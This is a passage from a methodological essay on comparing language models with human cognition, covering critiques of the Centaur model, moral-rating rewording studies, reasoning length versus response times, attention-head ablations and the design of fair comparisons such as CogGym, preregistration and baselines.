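The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that the group found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from people's. Centaur recalled too many digits and reacted too fast, according to O'Grady (2025) in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*.

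The memory result is unsurprising because Centaur can access every token in its prompt. But its training data, Psych-101, includes a digit-span experiment, in which people repeat lists of digits until they fail. Centaur was therefore trained on human failures at this kind of task, yet it did not show a human memory limit in the new test.

Da Pelo and colleagues scored Centaur's structure separately from its performance, as their framework requires. They derived four requirements from theories of the two-step task: learning step by step from feedback, planning with the ships' usual destinations, keeping information in memory, and having a limited memory. Centaur met only the requirement to keep information in memory. It scored 0.17 out of 1 for structure and 0.96 for matching human performance.

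The structure score depends on strict definitions. Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur no credit for learning from feedback because its weights stay fixed during a session. But a model can also adjust to feedback in its prompt, and they did not check Centaur's internal computations for steps that might do this.

### Can an untrained model do as well?

Da Pelo and colleagues also asked whether Centaur's good fit on the two-step task required training on human choices. They had five general-purpose models predict 300 human decisions, letting each look up a file describing the task's reward scheme. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.54 and the worst, DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.58. Centaur's published score was 0.51, and the cognitive model's was 0.61.

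The best of the five typically gave a probability of about 58% to the option a person chose, and Centaur gave about 60%. The difference was not statistically significant, but Centaur was significantly better than the other four. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that other systems can come close to Centaur's fit even when no one claims they have human-like mechanisms.

A control experiment they ran weakens this conclusion. When they removed information about the current trial's reward from the file, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, close to the 0.693 that a coin toss would score. Participants learn the reward only after they choose, so the original file may have given the models information that people did not have when choosing.

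The scores are also hard to compare directly. Centaur's score comes from the probabilities it assigned across thousands of choices. Da Pelo and colleagues could not get probabilities for all the other models, so they asked each model for the same decision 150 times and counted the answers. They set the temperature to zero, so the answers varied only because commercial systems do not run identically every time. They acknowledge that the comparison is approximate.

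The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Centaur's training was unnecessary. Even without this experiment, the tests with missing tasks and self-run simulations cast doubt on the claim that Centaur uses human mechanisms.

### Centaur as a predictor and as a theory

In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who reviewed the paper for Nature, calls Centaur the first model to do all these types of tasks "just like a human subject". In O'Grady's article, Katherine Storrs, a vision neuroscientist at the University of Auckland, says that the paper makes some unjustified sweeping claims but that the data and the model may prove useful in the long run.

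Binz and colleagues show how a predictor can help build a theory. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, rated them positively. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated a rule from the data in which people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the data better than the three rules in the original study, but Centaur fitted much better than all of them.

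The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the strict rule did not. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it, so they were not using the experts' reliability only to break ties. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting ratings and trusting the better experts, and the new formula fitted about as well as Centaur. On a measure that penalises extra constants, where lower is better, it scored 71.7, against 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the strict rule.

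Here Centaur's forecasts showed that people's choices were more predictable than the existing theory implied, and showed which choices the theory got wrong. The explanation is the new formula, which a psychologist can read and test on new products. The formula would be just as useful if Centaur had made its forecasts in a way completely unlike human thinking.

Binz and colleagues also suggest using Centaur to try out experiments, for instance to find the design with the largest effect or to estimate how many participants a study needs. This requires Centaur to simulate participants realistically while continuing from its own earlier choices, because an experiment nobody has run has no human choices to continue from. Namazova and colleagues' results are a good reason not to rely on Centaur for this yet, since a simulated participant that never adapts to a reversal could lead a psychologist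 to abandon a good experiment.

The case for Centaur as a theory of the mind is weaker. The Nature paper describes turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step, which is partly consistent with Bowers and colleagues' point that prediction is not explanation. But the paper also says Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language, and the card-sorting test is a counterexample.

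Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's findings and had received no response when it published. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the broader programme "is not refuted", since Liu and Ding tested only four tasks, but that they had done enough to shift the burden of proof. That seems fair for claims about understanding, though Centaur still leads in forecasting results on familiar experiments.

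### Moral ratings and a change of meaning

In the second close fit, Dillion and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's ratings from earlier studies. The scenarios ranged from good deeds to minor offences, such as yelling at a waiter, to serious harm. The correlation was 0.95 and was similarly high for people of different ages and genders. The result suggested that a model might stand in for participants in some studies.

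In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that the model had done well because the scenarios used familiar wording. They wrote a second version of 30 scenarios, changing few words but much of the meaning, sometimes by altering a single letter. People and several models, including GPT-4 and Centaur, rated both versions.

The table shows average ratings for eight of the pairs, with negative numbers for immoral acts and positive numbers for moral ones. The words before each arrow are from the original version, and the words after it are from the new one.

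| Scenario | People, original | People, reworded | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays off debts before buying *things for themselves* → *food for their children* | 2.56 | −0.32 | 3.70 | 3.81 |
| *Broke* → *took* a wounded combatant's hand to gain information | −2.30 | −1.16 | −3.94 | −2.59 |
| Housed nieces and nephews because their sister was *very unwell* → *too lenient* | 3.40 | 1.90 | 3.89 | 3.77 |
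| Closed the elevator door on an elderly *neighbour* → *mosquito* | −2.36 | 1.22 | −3.47 | −3.28 |
| Copied a classmate's exam *answers* → *notes* | −2.24 | −1.27 | −3.80 | −2.37 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Declined a job with a *weapons* → *cancer treatment* company | 2.40 | 1.42 | 3.86 | 3.79 |
| Drove *an hour* → *a second* out of their way for a friend | 3.14 | 3.01 | 3.78 | 3.76 |

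Across these eight pairs, the rewording moved people's ratings by 1.8 points on average and GPT-4's by 0.4. The correlation between people's ratings and GPT-4's fell from 0.99 for the original versions to 0.54 for the new ones. Eight pairs are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the drop is large.

The original correlation was easy to achieve because people rated all eight original acts as clearly good or clearly bad. A rule that gave 1 to the four good acts and −1 to the four bad ones would also correlate with people's ratings at 0.99. Dillion and colleagues' full set of 464 was more varied, but it also mixed good deeds with bad ones, so part of their 0.95 correlation probably comes only from telling the two apart. If the same rule kept the original labels and ignored the rewording, it would score 0.60 on the new versions, slightly better than GPT-4 did.

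In a second test, Schröder and colleagues checked whether a single line could describe how ratings of the original versions relate to ratings of the new ones for both people and models, as it would if both responded to the changes in the same way. They predicted that separate lines would fit better, and they conclude from their results that language models do not simulate human psychology. They also found that different models rated the new versions very differently, so a researcher's results depend on which model they use.

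They explain the failures by arguing that language models generalise to text with similar words and should not be expected to generalise to similar meanings. The ratings for the mosquito and the shaved elder fit this explanation well, but those for two other pairs do not. GPT-4's rating rose by 1.35 points when the combatant's hand was no longer broken and by 1.43 when the student copied only notes, slightly more than people's ratings did. GPT-4's ratings therefore reflected some changes of meaning but not others.

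Some of the new sentences are also strange. A reader might take "shave" for a misspelling of "shame", and GPT-4 may have done so. People also disagreed more about the new versions. Their ratings for the shaved elder averaged 0.48, with a standard deviation of 2.26. GPT-4's standard deviation on the same item was 0.17.

Schröder and colleagues wrote the sentences to expose a weakness, so the results don't show how often models would fail on scenarios a psychologist might write for an ordinary study. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a newer model's ratings might well reflect the mosquito. But 30 sentences are enough to show that a correlation of 0.95 on one set of scenarios does not guarantee human-like ratings on another set that looks almost the same.

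They recommend checking a model against human responses for every new application. This would reduce the savings from using simulated participants, but a researcher with 500 new scenarios could collect human ratings for 50 of them and still save most of the cost. The 50 would have to include scenarios in which a small change of wording should change people's judgements.

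## Evidence about the process behind an answer

Changing the wording of a test only produces more answers to compare. Researchers can also time people's responses, measure how much text a model writes before it answers, and ask both to explain their answers. If the model is open, they can switch off parts of it and check whether its answers still resemble people's.

### Response times and reasoning length

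Psychologists treat response time as a clue to how much work a problem takes. The theory that children add by counting up was based on response times. A model's response time depends mostly on its hardware, so researchers instead count the tokens in its chain of thought, the steps it writes out before its final answer.

De Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) compared the two measures in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They gave people and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, seven kinds of problem. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic was the least demanding for both. The most demanding were ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, adapted the other six kinds for a later study and give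 these numbers:

| Task | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in digits and in words (two kinds) | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Chains of relations, such as A above B and B above C | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive judgements about causes | 144 | 58 |

Within each kind of problem, human response time and model reasoning length had an average correlation of 0.57. Across the averages for the seven kinds, the correlation was 0.97. In a thread about the paper, de Varda (2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 for all the individual problems pooled.

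The between-task correlation of 0.97 comes from only seven data points and is high largely because ARC puzzles take much longer than sums. The pooled correlation of 0.92 also comes mostly from differences between tasks. If a share $f$ of the variation in both measures lies between tasks, the pooled correlation is roughly $0.97f + 0.57(1-f)$, which equals 0.92 when $f$ is about 0.88. The within-task correlation of 0.57 is more informative, because it means that reasoning length accounts for about a third of the variance in people's response times within a task.

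### Could shared difficulty explain the correlation?

Harder problems take longer for almost any system that works in steps. A pupil who adds in columns and a program that counts up one at a time both need longer for 48 + 37 than for 4 + 3. We should therefore expect a person's and a model's solution times to correlate positively even if their methods are quite different.

PNAS published three critiques of the study, which Hu and Wang summarise. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without working alike. Vankov and colleagues changed a setting meant to control how much the model GPT-OSS-120B reasons, and found that this barely affected accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long chains of reasoning for "2 + 2 = ?", so they suspected that much of the text was habit. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing how people and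 models divide effort between problems, not claiming that both go through the same steps.

Hu and Wang then tested whether the correlation depends on the effort setting by running two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort. The correlation across tasks was about 0.89 at all three settings, and the correlations within tasks, which ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, also hardly changed. Hu and Wang take this as a sign that the models learned a stable way of allocating effort during training. But the setting had little effect on how much the models wrote, especially on arithmetic. Hu and Wang note in their methods that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the manipulation did not change the length of the reasoning.

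Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more useful. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder version of a problem, for instance when it had three numbers instead of two. People were reliably slower on sums that required carrying when the sums were written in digits, but not when they were written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning lengths followed a similar pattern. This is evidence against the idea that how much the models write is pure habit, but it is only weak evidence that they use the same method as people, since carrying adds a step to any written addition. Hu and Wang also infer the difference between digits and words from one effect being statistically significant and the other not, without testing the difference directly.

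In one study, smaller models learned by imitating the written reasoning of larger ones. The small models still wrote at length, but the average correlation between the length of their reasoning and people's response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the larger models. So writing at length does not by itself produce the correlation. Training that rewards correct answers probably teaches a model to write more on problems where extra steps help, which tend to be the problems where people need more steps too.

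The length of the question is another possible explanation. Long questions take people longer to read, and models may write more about them. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which used problems about finding the best explanation for something, question length correlated with response time at 0.669. The researchers therefore computed partial correlations, which remove the part of each measure that length can predict. If $t$ is reasoning length, $h$ is human response time and $\ell$ is question length, the formula is

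$$r_{th\cdot \ell} = \frac{r_{th} - r_{t\ell}\, r_{h\ell}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{t\ell}^2)(1-r_{h\ell}^2)}}$$

Suppose reasoning length and response time correlate at 0.57, and question length correlates at 0.6 with reasoning length and at 0.669 with response time. Controlling for question length then reduces the correlation between reasoning length and response time to 0.28. In the actual study, the partial correlation for GPT-OSS-120B remained highly significant, so question length did not fully explain the relationship. However, controlling for question length does not remove the effect of difficulty.

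Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, held difficulty constant by comparing successes and failures on the same problem. Models wrote more when they got a problem wrong than when they got it right, while people spent less time on the attempts they got wrong. Yet across problems, both took longer on the harder ones, so a correlation between problem averages would miss this difference. One possible reason for it, suggested by the title, is that people give up while models keep going. The similarity between people and models disappears once difficulty is fixed, which is the best evidence so far that shared difficulty accounts for much of the correlation.

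The correlation between reasoning length and people's response times is also much weaker on some tasks. Kamath and colleagues measured it for seven models in a study of everyday inferences. The highest correlation was 0.25, for Qwen3, and GLM-4.6's was −0.02. Reasoning length was more closely related to how much people disagreed about an item, with a correlation of 0.50 for Gemini 3. People's response times correlated with their disagreement at 0.31. Noise in the response times may partly explain the weak correlations, since people moving a slider at home vary in speed for many reasons.

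*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested 50 items made of invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini reasoned longer on items that took people longer, but the study found no general correspondence across models.

The correlation also holds for some matters of judgement, not just for problems with a provably correct answer. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, found it for judgements about online posts in all three frontier models tested. People took longer and models wrote more when important features of the posts were held constant, which presumably made the choice harder. Here too, then, both measures seem to rise with difficulty.

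### The reasons that people and models give

The content of a chain of thought, like its length, is limited evidence about whether models reason like people. Kamath and colleagues read a sample of 100 chains and found that 90 discussed alternatives before giving a number. For example, when asked how likely it was that someone with a flat bicycle tyre pumped it up, one model mentioned that the owner might replace the tube or take the bike to a shop. People may weigh alternatives in the same way, but the participants only moved a slider, so their answers can't confirm this.

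The reason a model or a person gives for an answer may not be the one that produced it. De Varda told MIT News that reasoning models' text often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and that the real computation probably happens in an abstract, non-linguistic form. Hu, in the third PNAS critique, suggested that the text may help the model produce what comes next without describing how it does so. Human reports have the same weakness, as some children's accounts of their own counting showed.

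Stated reasons are still useful for generating hypotheses. If a model's explanation contains a rule, a researcher can test that rule against other possible rules on new items, as Siegler did with children's rules for the balance scale. The researcher can also delete or alter a step in the model's text, which can't be done in the same way with a human participant's thoughts, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the step influenced the answer, but it may still be a poor description of the computation.

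### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions from it

Researchers can also learn about the process by dividing a task into parts. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) did this with a game in which pressing one of four buttons produces red or green. One button gives red 90% of the time, and the others give it half the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses, with up to three buttons blocked on any round, and then has to say which button favors red.

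Bayes' theorem gives the best conclusion from any set of presses. Each red multiplies the pressed button's weight by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and each green multiplies it by 0.2 (0.1/0.5). A player who has pressed only button A and got three reds should give A a weight of 5.8 and each of the others a weight of 1, so A has a probability of 66%. If the next press of A gives green, the probability drops to 28%.

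This lets the researchers separate two sources of failure: poor inference and poor sampling, meaning a poor choice of which buttons to press. They calculate how often an ideal reasoner would pick the right button given the presses a player made. The loss from poor inference is that rate minus the player's own success rate. The loss from poor sampling is the success rate of a near-optimal player that also chooses its own presses, minus the ideal reasoner's rate. For example, if a player wins 55% of games, an ideal reasoner with the same presses wins 65%, and the near-optimal player wins 75%, the player loses ten percentage points to poor inference and ten to poor sampling.

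Forty-six people played 100 games each, and each model played at least 1,400. People found the right button in about 61% of games, roughly the same as GPT-5 mini, the best model. Success rates alone don't show how people and models differed. The best reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but the most successful quarter of people chose which buttons to press much better than any model. Letting models reason for longer greatly improved their conclusions but only slightly improved their choice of presses.

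The sampling comparison is not perfectly even because people used a graphical display that did not let them press a blocked button, whereas the models played in text and sometimes wasted a turn by choosing one.

Guiomar and colleagues next fitted a model of the decision process to every player's choices. One of its four components is memory, which follows

$$h_t = (1-\beta)\,h_{t-1} + \Delta h_t$$

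where $h_t$ is the evidence accumulated by round $t$ and $\Delta h_t$ is the evidence from that round. At $\beta = 0$, the player weighs all rounds equally. At $\beta = 0.2$, evidence from five rounds ago counts only a third as much as new evidence, and at negative values early evidence counts too much. The other components describe how firmly the player acts on the evidence, any preference for particular buttons, and how well the player avoids blocked ones. With longer reasoning, most models' $\beta$ moved closer to zero and their final choices followed the evidence more firmly, which brought them closer to skilled people.

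Guiomar and colleagues conclude that reasoning aligns models with human cognition. But skilled people play this game well, so any improvement in a model's inference also makes its choices more like theirs. The fitted memory component also summarizes choices. A value of 0.2 means that a player chose as if old evidence had faded, which doesn't show that anything faded inside the player. Guiomar and colleagues treat such quantities as hypotheses to check against models' internal activity.

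### Everyday problems about causes

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared the behaviour of people and models and examined what happens inside the models. They wanted to know whether people and models reason about everyday events using a world model or pattern matching. A world model is an abstract representation of how things relate that applies in the same way whatever the objects are. In pattern matching, the answer depends on the whole situation, including details that should not matter.

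The test had 433 short problems in 11 categories. In one problem, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the participant has to choose whether the soup gets colder or warmer. The intended answer is "colder", because the soup is not on the stove, but only 31% of people chose it. Other problems asked for the cause instead of the outcome. When told that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, 95% correctly answered that the soup was on the table.

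The researchers tested 142 people and 46 models. For the 42 open models, they measured how much higher the model scored the right option than the wrong one, so a negative number means the wrong option scored higher. The table compares people with gemma-4-12b, a fairly small open model from Google that fitted the human data best.

| Category | People's accuracy | Gemma's average margin |
|---|---|---|
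| An object's state changes | 92% | 15.7 |
| An object's state stays the same | 79% | 2.7 |
| An object's position changes | 88% | 12.0 |
| An object's position stays the same | 70% | −1.0 |
| In front, behind, left or right of a distant place | 75% | 4.5 |
| In front, behind, left or right of a nearby object | 67% | 1.3 |
| North, south, east or west of a distant place | 64% | −2.5 |
| North, south, east or west of a nearby object | 58% | −7.3 |

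Each of the 11 categories had both kinds of question, and across the resulting 22 data points the correlation between people and Gemma was 0.89. Much of this correlation reflects broad differences in difficulty, such as questions about compass directions being harder than those about spilled water. Studdiford and Lupyan describe the agreement within categories as moderate. They also chose Gemma from 42 candidates because it fit well, so it would probably fit somewhat less well on new problems.

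The most accurate models predicted people's accuracy less well because they avoided many human mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, compared with 71% for people and 61% for gemma-4-12b.

When people in a second group retried questions they had got wrong, they tended to repeat their mistakes and could write justifications for them, so people's mistakes were not just carelessness.

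The researchers then wrote 96 problems from six templates, changing only the object within each template. Of the people told that coffee was on the table when Ali turned on the stove, 79% said that the coffee would get colder, compared with fewer than 1% of those told the same about stew. Gemma's answers also varied with the object and correlated with people's at 0.40 across the 96 problems.

### Switching off attention heads

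Either kind of reasoning could produce such answers. To find out which parts of Gemma made its answers human-like, Studdiford and Lupyan examined its attention heads, small components in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They sorted the heads by swapping activations, the numbers that a component produces as the model processes a text:

1. Take a problem, such as one in which a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where the painting is now. The answer is still "north".
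2. Write three versions that change only the content, such as replacing the painting with a mountain. The right answer stays the same.
3. Write three versions that change the abstract relation, such as replacing "north" with "south". The right answer changes.
4. Process a changed version and record what one head produces. Then process the original problem with that head's output replaced by the recorded one, leaving everything else alone.
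5. Measure how much the margin between the right and the wrong option changes. Repeat this for every head and problem, and average the results.

If replacing one head's output with the output recorded for "mountain" cuts the margin from 4 to 1, but using the one recorded for "south" cuts it only to 3.5, the head is content-sensitive. A head with the opposite pattern is abstraction-sensitive. To cover more models, the researchers estimated these effects from each head's direct contribution to the answer scores. The estimates miss any influence that passes through later layers, but they agreed closely with the results of switching off single heads.

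The researchers then used ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see which behaviour depends on it. They set the outputs of the most content-sensitive heads to zero, starting with a few and going up to half of all heads, and recomputed the correlation with human responses each time. They did the same with the most abstraction-sensitive heads and with heads chosen at random.

Switching off even a few of Gemma's content-sensitive heads weakened its correlation with human responses. In a regression over all the ablations, the correlation was about 0.20 lower than after switching off the same number of abstraction-sensitive heads, and 0.21 lower than after switching off random ones. Across 15 models, the differences were 0.14 and 0.12. Gemma also had heads that responded to abstract relations, but its correlation with human responses depended on them no more than on random heads.

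Damage that makes a model worse at everything could also make it resemble people less, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Across the 15 models, switching off content-sensitive heads did lower accuracy more than either alternative, though this effect was less certain than the effect on the match with people. In gemma-4-12b, however, random ablations seem to have lowered accuracy more than content-sensitive ones did, while reducing the match less.

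The result is close to guaranteed for the 96 problems that differ only in the object. A head that responds identically to coffee and stew cannot make the model answer differently for them, so any agreement with people about which objects make a template harder must come from parts of the model that respond to the object. The original 433 problems are a better test because they also vary in their abstract relations.

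### From attention heads to human reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning, though they do not deny that either can also represent abstract relations. They argue that pattern matching suits everyday life, where the right conclusion often depends on details that an abstract model would leave out.

The problems themselves cause some trouble for this conclusion. In several of the examples they print, the answer marked as correct is doubtful or wrong:

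| Problem | Marked correct | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A painting on Ali's left moves left. Which side of Ali is it on? | Right | 30% |
| Milwaukee is south of Mark, who walks and ends up northeast of it. Which way did he go? | West | 27% |
| Ali holds a tennis ball, and a ping-pong ball is on the floor. Does Ali drop or pick up the ping-pong ball to bring them closer? | Drop | 20% |
| A bowling ball is close to Ali, who throws it. Is it now close or far? | Close | 10% |

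On the first three, most people answered correctly, but the study marked them wrong. A model that also chose the sensible option would appear to share their error. Mismarked problems probably do little harm to the correlation, because they lower both people's accuracy and the model's margin. But they make human reasoning look worse than it is, and they affect which failures need an explanation. The printed examples are the most extreme, so we can't tell from them how many of the 433 problems are mismarked.

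Other answers depend on what the reader assumes. If a very short story mentions that Ali turned on the stove, a reader may reasonably assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. Coffee is usually hot when served, so it will cool. Someone with an excellent world model could make these assumptions and so answer differently for coffee and stew. Therefore, the fact that a person's or model's answers change with the content is not enough to show pattern matching.

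The ablations are also direct evidence only about models. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that they cannot probe human representations in this way. People's answers show, without any experiment on Gemma, that the object matters to them. But to claim that their answers depend on the object for the same reason as Gemma's is again to infer a shared mechanism from a behavioural match. The ablations make it clearer which mechanism is responsible in the model, but they barely change the probability that a different mechanism could produce the same answers in people.

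Brain recordings can provide evidence from the human side. In *Human-like learning in reasoning models*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues compared a reasoning model with people who played unfamiliar games in a brain scanner. They tested how similarly the model and the people behaved, and how well the model's internal representations predicted the players' brain activity. The second test adds a measure that does not depend on people's answers or what they say about them. But it also measures fit, so its value depends on how well models with different mechanisms predict the same recordings.

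## Designing and reporting a fair comparison

A researcher has to make most of the choices in a comparison before collecting any answers, because it is hard to bring 100 children back for another session, even though a model can easily be rerun after the researcher sees the results.

CogGym, a collection of experiments that Wu and colleagues released in September 2026, shows both the benefits and the limits of careful preparation. It contains 258 experiments from 100 published papers by more than 30 research labs, and Wu and colleagues used it to test 50 models. Most of the experiments concern everyday reasoning, such as working out what another person knows or predicting how objects will move.

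### The claim and its rivals

Different claims need different evidence, so a researcher should start by writing down the claim. Lin (2025) distinguishes four kinds of claim, from the least to the most demanding, in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. The table applies them to the chicken item.

| Kind of claim | Example | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
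| The model is a useful tool | It sorts children's answers into response types correctly | Agreement with human coders |
| The model behaves in a certain way | It tends to answer by association | Stable answers across runs and equivalent wordings |
| The model simulates people | Its response proportions match those of Dutch seven-year-olds | Also a match with data from that population |
| The model is a theory of how people think | It relates the horse to the stable by the same steps as a child | Also experiments that change the model's internal workings, such as ablation |

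CogGym records only answers, so it can support claims about how a model behaves and how well it simulates people, but not the claim that the model takes the same steps as people do.

The researcher then lists other ways the model could produce a match. In *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, Ivanova (2023) says the most prominent shortcut for language models is association between words that often occur together. On the chicken item, a model might pick the word most strongly associated with "chicken", or it might have memorised the published test. A researcher who thinks of these explanations only after seeing a close match will be tempted to mention just the ones the data rule out.

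### Items on which the rivals disagree

Suppose the researcher adds "sheep is to wool as chicken is to ...?", with the same answer options as the original item. The relational answer changes from "coop" to "feathers", which was an associative answer on the original item. A solver that ignores the first pair of words will choose each answer equally often on both items. Its shares of "coop" and "feathers" cannot add up to more than 100%, so its relational answers cannot average more than 50% over the two items. A solver that does much better than that must be using the first pair somehow.

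*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends basing test items on an explicit theory of the ability being tested. The theory should specify what the ability consists of and how behaviour should change when the task changes. Many tests of whether models understand other people's thoughts rely on one story, in which a character will look for an object in the wrong place because the character did not see someone move it. A review of research on children found 220 tasks and measures of this ability, so success on one story is little evidence of success on the others.

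Ying and colleagues also want richer, more realistic tasks that combine several abilities and keep the ambiguous cases that test writers usually throw out. Such tasks are a better guide to how a model will behave alongside people, but they contain more cues, so it is harder to tell which one a solver used. Ying and colleagues suggest removing one piece of information at a time, for both people and models, which helps. For a claim about mechanism, though, plain items like the two about chickens will usually be more informative.

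### Instructions, practice and response format

People in an experiment usually get instructions and practice, and leaving these out of the prompt can make a model look incapable. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, describes an example involving nested grammar, where one subject-verb pair sits inside another. In "The keys that the man near the doors holds are rusty", "man" and "holds" sit between "keys" and "are". Lakretz and colleagues tested GPT-2 on such constructions in 2022 and suggested that models of its kind are fundamentally limited compared with people, but GPT-2 had not received the instructions, examples and feedback that the people had.

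Andrew Lampinen, who also led the study of content effects, then gave language models context comparable to the training the human participants received. The models did better than people, even in the hardest conditions.

The same principle limits how much help a model should get. Ivanova argues that if people do well without practice, a model should have to do well without examples in its prompt. A researcher who departs from this should say so and explain why.

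How a solver has to respond also matters. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrow the term "task demands" from research on children to describe challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, turning a sum into a story adds a reading demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

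Hu and Frank compared a more and a less demanding format on four tasks, using 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters:

| Task | More demanding | Less demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies between digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of given options |
| Trick sums | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the correct and the tempting answer |
| Predicting a word | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read off the word's probability |
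| Judging grammar | Answer a question about which sentence is better | Compare the two sentences' probabilities |

Models generally did better in the less demanding format, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. This difference between small and large models was statistically significant on every task except the trick sums. Hu and Frank also tested saved checkpoints of one model on digit analogies and word prediction, and the model showed these abilities earlier in training when the format was less demanding.

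A researcher who tests analogy only with a demanding response format might conclude that a model acquires analogy at a certain size or stage, when it has instead learned to handle the format. A small model and a four-year-old could also get similarly low scores because both struggle with the format rather than with analogy.

Choosing between options is not always easier than writing an answer. Hu and Frank mention a study in which choosing was harder, possibly because the wrong options were deliberately tempting. The safest course is to try two formats and report the results of both.

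CogGym reduces accidental differences between the human and model versions of a task by generating both from one specification, a set of files containing the instructions, items, questions and response options. Software turns these files into a web page for people and a prompt for models, so a correction to the wording reaches both. An AI agent drafts the specification from the original materials, and a researcher compares the result with the original experiment and asks for changes until the two match. The process takes about an hour per experiment.

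A shared specification guarantees that people and the model get the same question, but they still answer it under different conditions. A person works through the trials in a row and drags a slider, whereas the model gets each trial in a separate prompt and writes a number with a brief reason. The same question may therefore make different demands on each.

### Wordings, runs and models

Even a well-matched prompt is only one of many a careful researcher could have written. Lin cites a study in which models' moral judgements shifted dramatically when a label in the text was changed from "Case 1" to "(A)".

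In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much such choices can matter. The human data came from 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins simulated these people in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the personal facts in the prompt, and whether the questions came together or separately.

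Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26 among the people, while the correlation among the simulated people ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The best set-up gave 0.24, but raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed this to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00. Set-ups that did well on one measure often did badly on another.

Cummins then applied 66 set-ups to a widely cited 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues. Agreement between the human and simulated patterns of correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, depending on the set-up. A researcher could defend any of these set-ups, so reporting only one could make the agreement look weak or strong.

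Preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting data, prevents researchers from choosing a set-up after seeing its results. The plan should name the prompts, settings, measures and number of runs. A researcher who can't justify one set-up over another can run several and report all the results.

Running the same prompt more times is no substitute for testing other wordings. Wu and colleagues ran each trial ten times per model. When they varied the number of runs from 5 to 50 for one model, its average $R^2$ stayed between 0.48 and 0.49. CogGym uses one standard wording, so the extra runs made the estimate for that wording more precise but could not show how the results would change with another. Lin adds that counting runs as independent participants can make small differences look statistically significant.

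The researcher must also decide whether the model should answer as one participant or predict how a group of people would answer. The choice matters because a model's repeated answers vary little. On text experiments, the median distance between Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and people's was 0.29 when Wu and colleagues sampled ten runs, but 0.11 when they asked the model to estimate the share of people giving each answer. CogGym's published distances use the second method, so they measure how well a model can describe human variation, not how much its own answers vary.

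Testing several models guards against a result that holds for only one of them. But a second model may add little, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to match people, or fail to, on the same CogGym experiments. Commercial models change or disappear, so Ivanova recommends using open models for basic research and recording the date of any test on a commercial one.

A broad set of experiments can also change the ranking of models. Centaur, which Binz and colleagues trained on people's choices, had an average $R^2$ of 0.42 on CogGym's text experiments. The standard instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.48 without that training.

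### Baselines and contamination

A baseline is a deliberately simple program given the same test as the model, such as one that always picks the word most closely associated with "chicken".

The history of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Ivanova recounts, shows why baselines are necessary. Its questions come in pairs, such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it's too small" and the same sentence ending in "too large". The reader must decide what "it" refers to, and the answer changes with the last word. The designers intended the pairing to rule out answers based on word association.

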